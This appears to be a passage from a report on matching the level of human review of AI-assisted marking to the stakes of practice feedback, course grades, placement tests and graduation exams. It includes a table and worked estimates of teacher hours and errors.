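The amount of review should depend on how easily the school can reverse a decision, how close students are to a cut score, and how many later decisions will use the mark. It should also depend on the task. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with human markers on structured questions, essays and scientific plots, and found that performance was "sharply task-dependent".

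The last column of the table gives suggestions based on the evidence and the comparison above. They are not published standards.

| Use | Can the school reverse it? | Cut scores | Later uses | Suggested review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | Easily | None | None, if nobody records a mark | The teacher reads a few pieces each time |
| Course grade | Yes, until the grade is final | Several grade boundaries | Many, through the grade average | The teacher marks all heavily weighted work before seeing any software mark |
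| Placement test | Yes in the first weeks, less easily later | One, often decisive | Later courses and placements | Blind second marks near the cut score, a random sample, and other evidence about the student |
| Graduation exam | Slowly, and sometimes too late | One, decisive | Diploma, further study, jobs | A person marks every essay blind, and a third reader settles disputes |

#### Practice feedback

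Feedback on practice work is the safest use of software with little review. A commentary in Times Higher Education describes AI's value in low-stakes feedback as proven, but supports only a secondary role for it in high-stakes marking. The teacher should still read some of the practice work. If 30 students each write ten practice essays over the year, reading three from each set is enough to cover every student once, and reading six is enough to cover everyone twice. Choosing the order at random keeps students from guessing whose turn is next.

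The teacher should look particularly for mistakes that the software praised, because students are unlikely to question those. Students also need an easy way to ask for the teacher's opinion. Gordon and Walker cite a survey of more than 6,000 students, who liked AI feedback for its speed and clarity but rated human feedback more trustworthy.

If a practice mark goes into the gradebook and counts, the school should review it as part of a course grade.

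#### A course grade

A teacher can easily correct a mark during the course, but a final grade enters an average that other people may use for years. Suppose a teacher has 120 students who each write ten essays. Marking all 1,200 at ten minutes each would take 200 hours. If two of the essays are worth 30% of the grade each and the other eight are worth 5% each, the teacher can mark the two larger essays in 40 hours and cover 60% of the grade.

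Software could mark the other eight. If it marked all eight of a student's essays five points too low, the course score would fall by two points. The teacher should therefore review students within two points of a grade boundary before making the grades final. With boundaries ten points apart and scores spread evenly, about 48 students would need this review. Marking two of the small essays for each takes another 16 hours, and the teacher can read the rest if those two show a problem. The total is 56 hours, a little over a quarter of the time needed to mark everything.

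This plan would not satisfy City & Guilds, which requires an assessor to read every submission. It would also miss a student whom the software marked far too low on several small essays, unless the teacher adds a few random checks. At universities, external examiners can provide a further check. The University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* has them consider samples of AI-supported marking that counts towards a degree.

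#### A placement test

Suppose 1,000 new college students take an English placement test with a written answer, and the errors follow the same pattern as in the comparison. The engine would put 50 students in the wrong class, and blind second marking of the 250 essays nearest the cut score would reduce that to 18.

But relying on the test alone is probably a bigger problem than marking errors. By Scott-Clayton and colleagues' estimate, it would severely misplace roughly 330 of the 1,000 students. Better marking could help at most 50 of them. Once people have marked the essays near the cut score, the college would do better to look at students' high school records than to re-mark the other 750 essays.

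Placement is also fairly easy to change early on. In the first two weeks, a teacher who has not seen the test scores can read a piece of each student's writing and recommend a move.

#### A graduation exam

Here a person should read every essay without seeing the engine's mark, as the Cambridge-led team recommends. The exam body should hold back disputed results until a third reader has settled them. The first reading takes ten minutes a student, and the third readings add some time, but the total is not much for a decision about a diploma. In the comparison, 100 errors remain after these steps, so students still need retests and a free appeal.

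An exam body that cannot have people read every essay should start with the essays of students who would fail. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 would fail. Reading those and the 1,000 just above the cut score takes about 417 hours, the same as reading the 2,500 nearest the cut score, but people would also see any essay that the engine wrongly marked far below it. The remaining errors would mostly be undeserved passes well above the cut score, and a random sample of the other 7,500 essays would show roughly how common they are.
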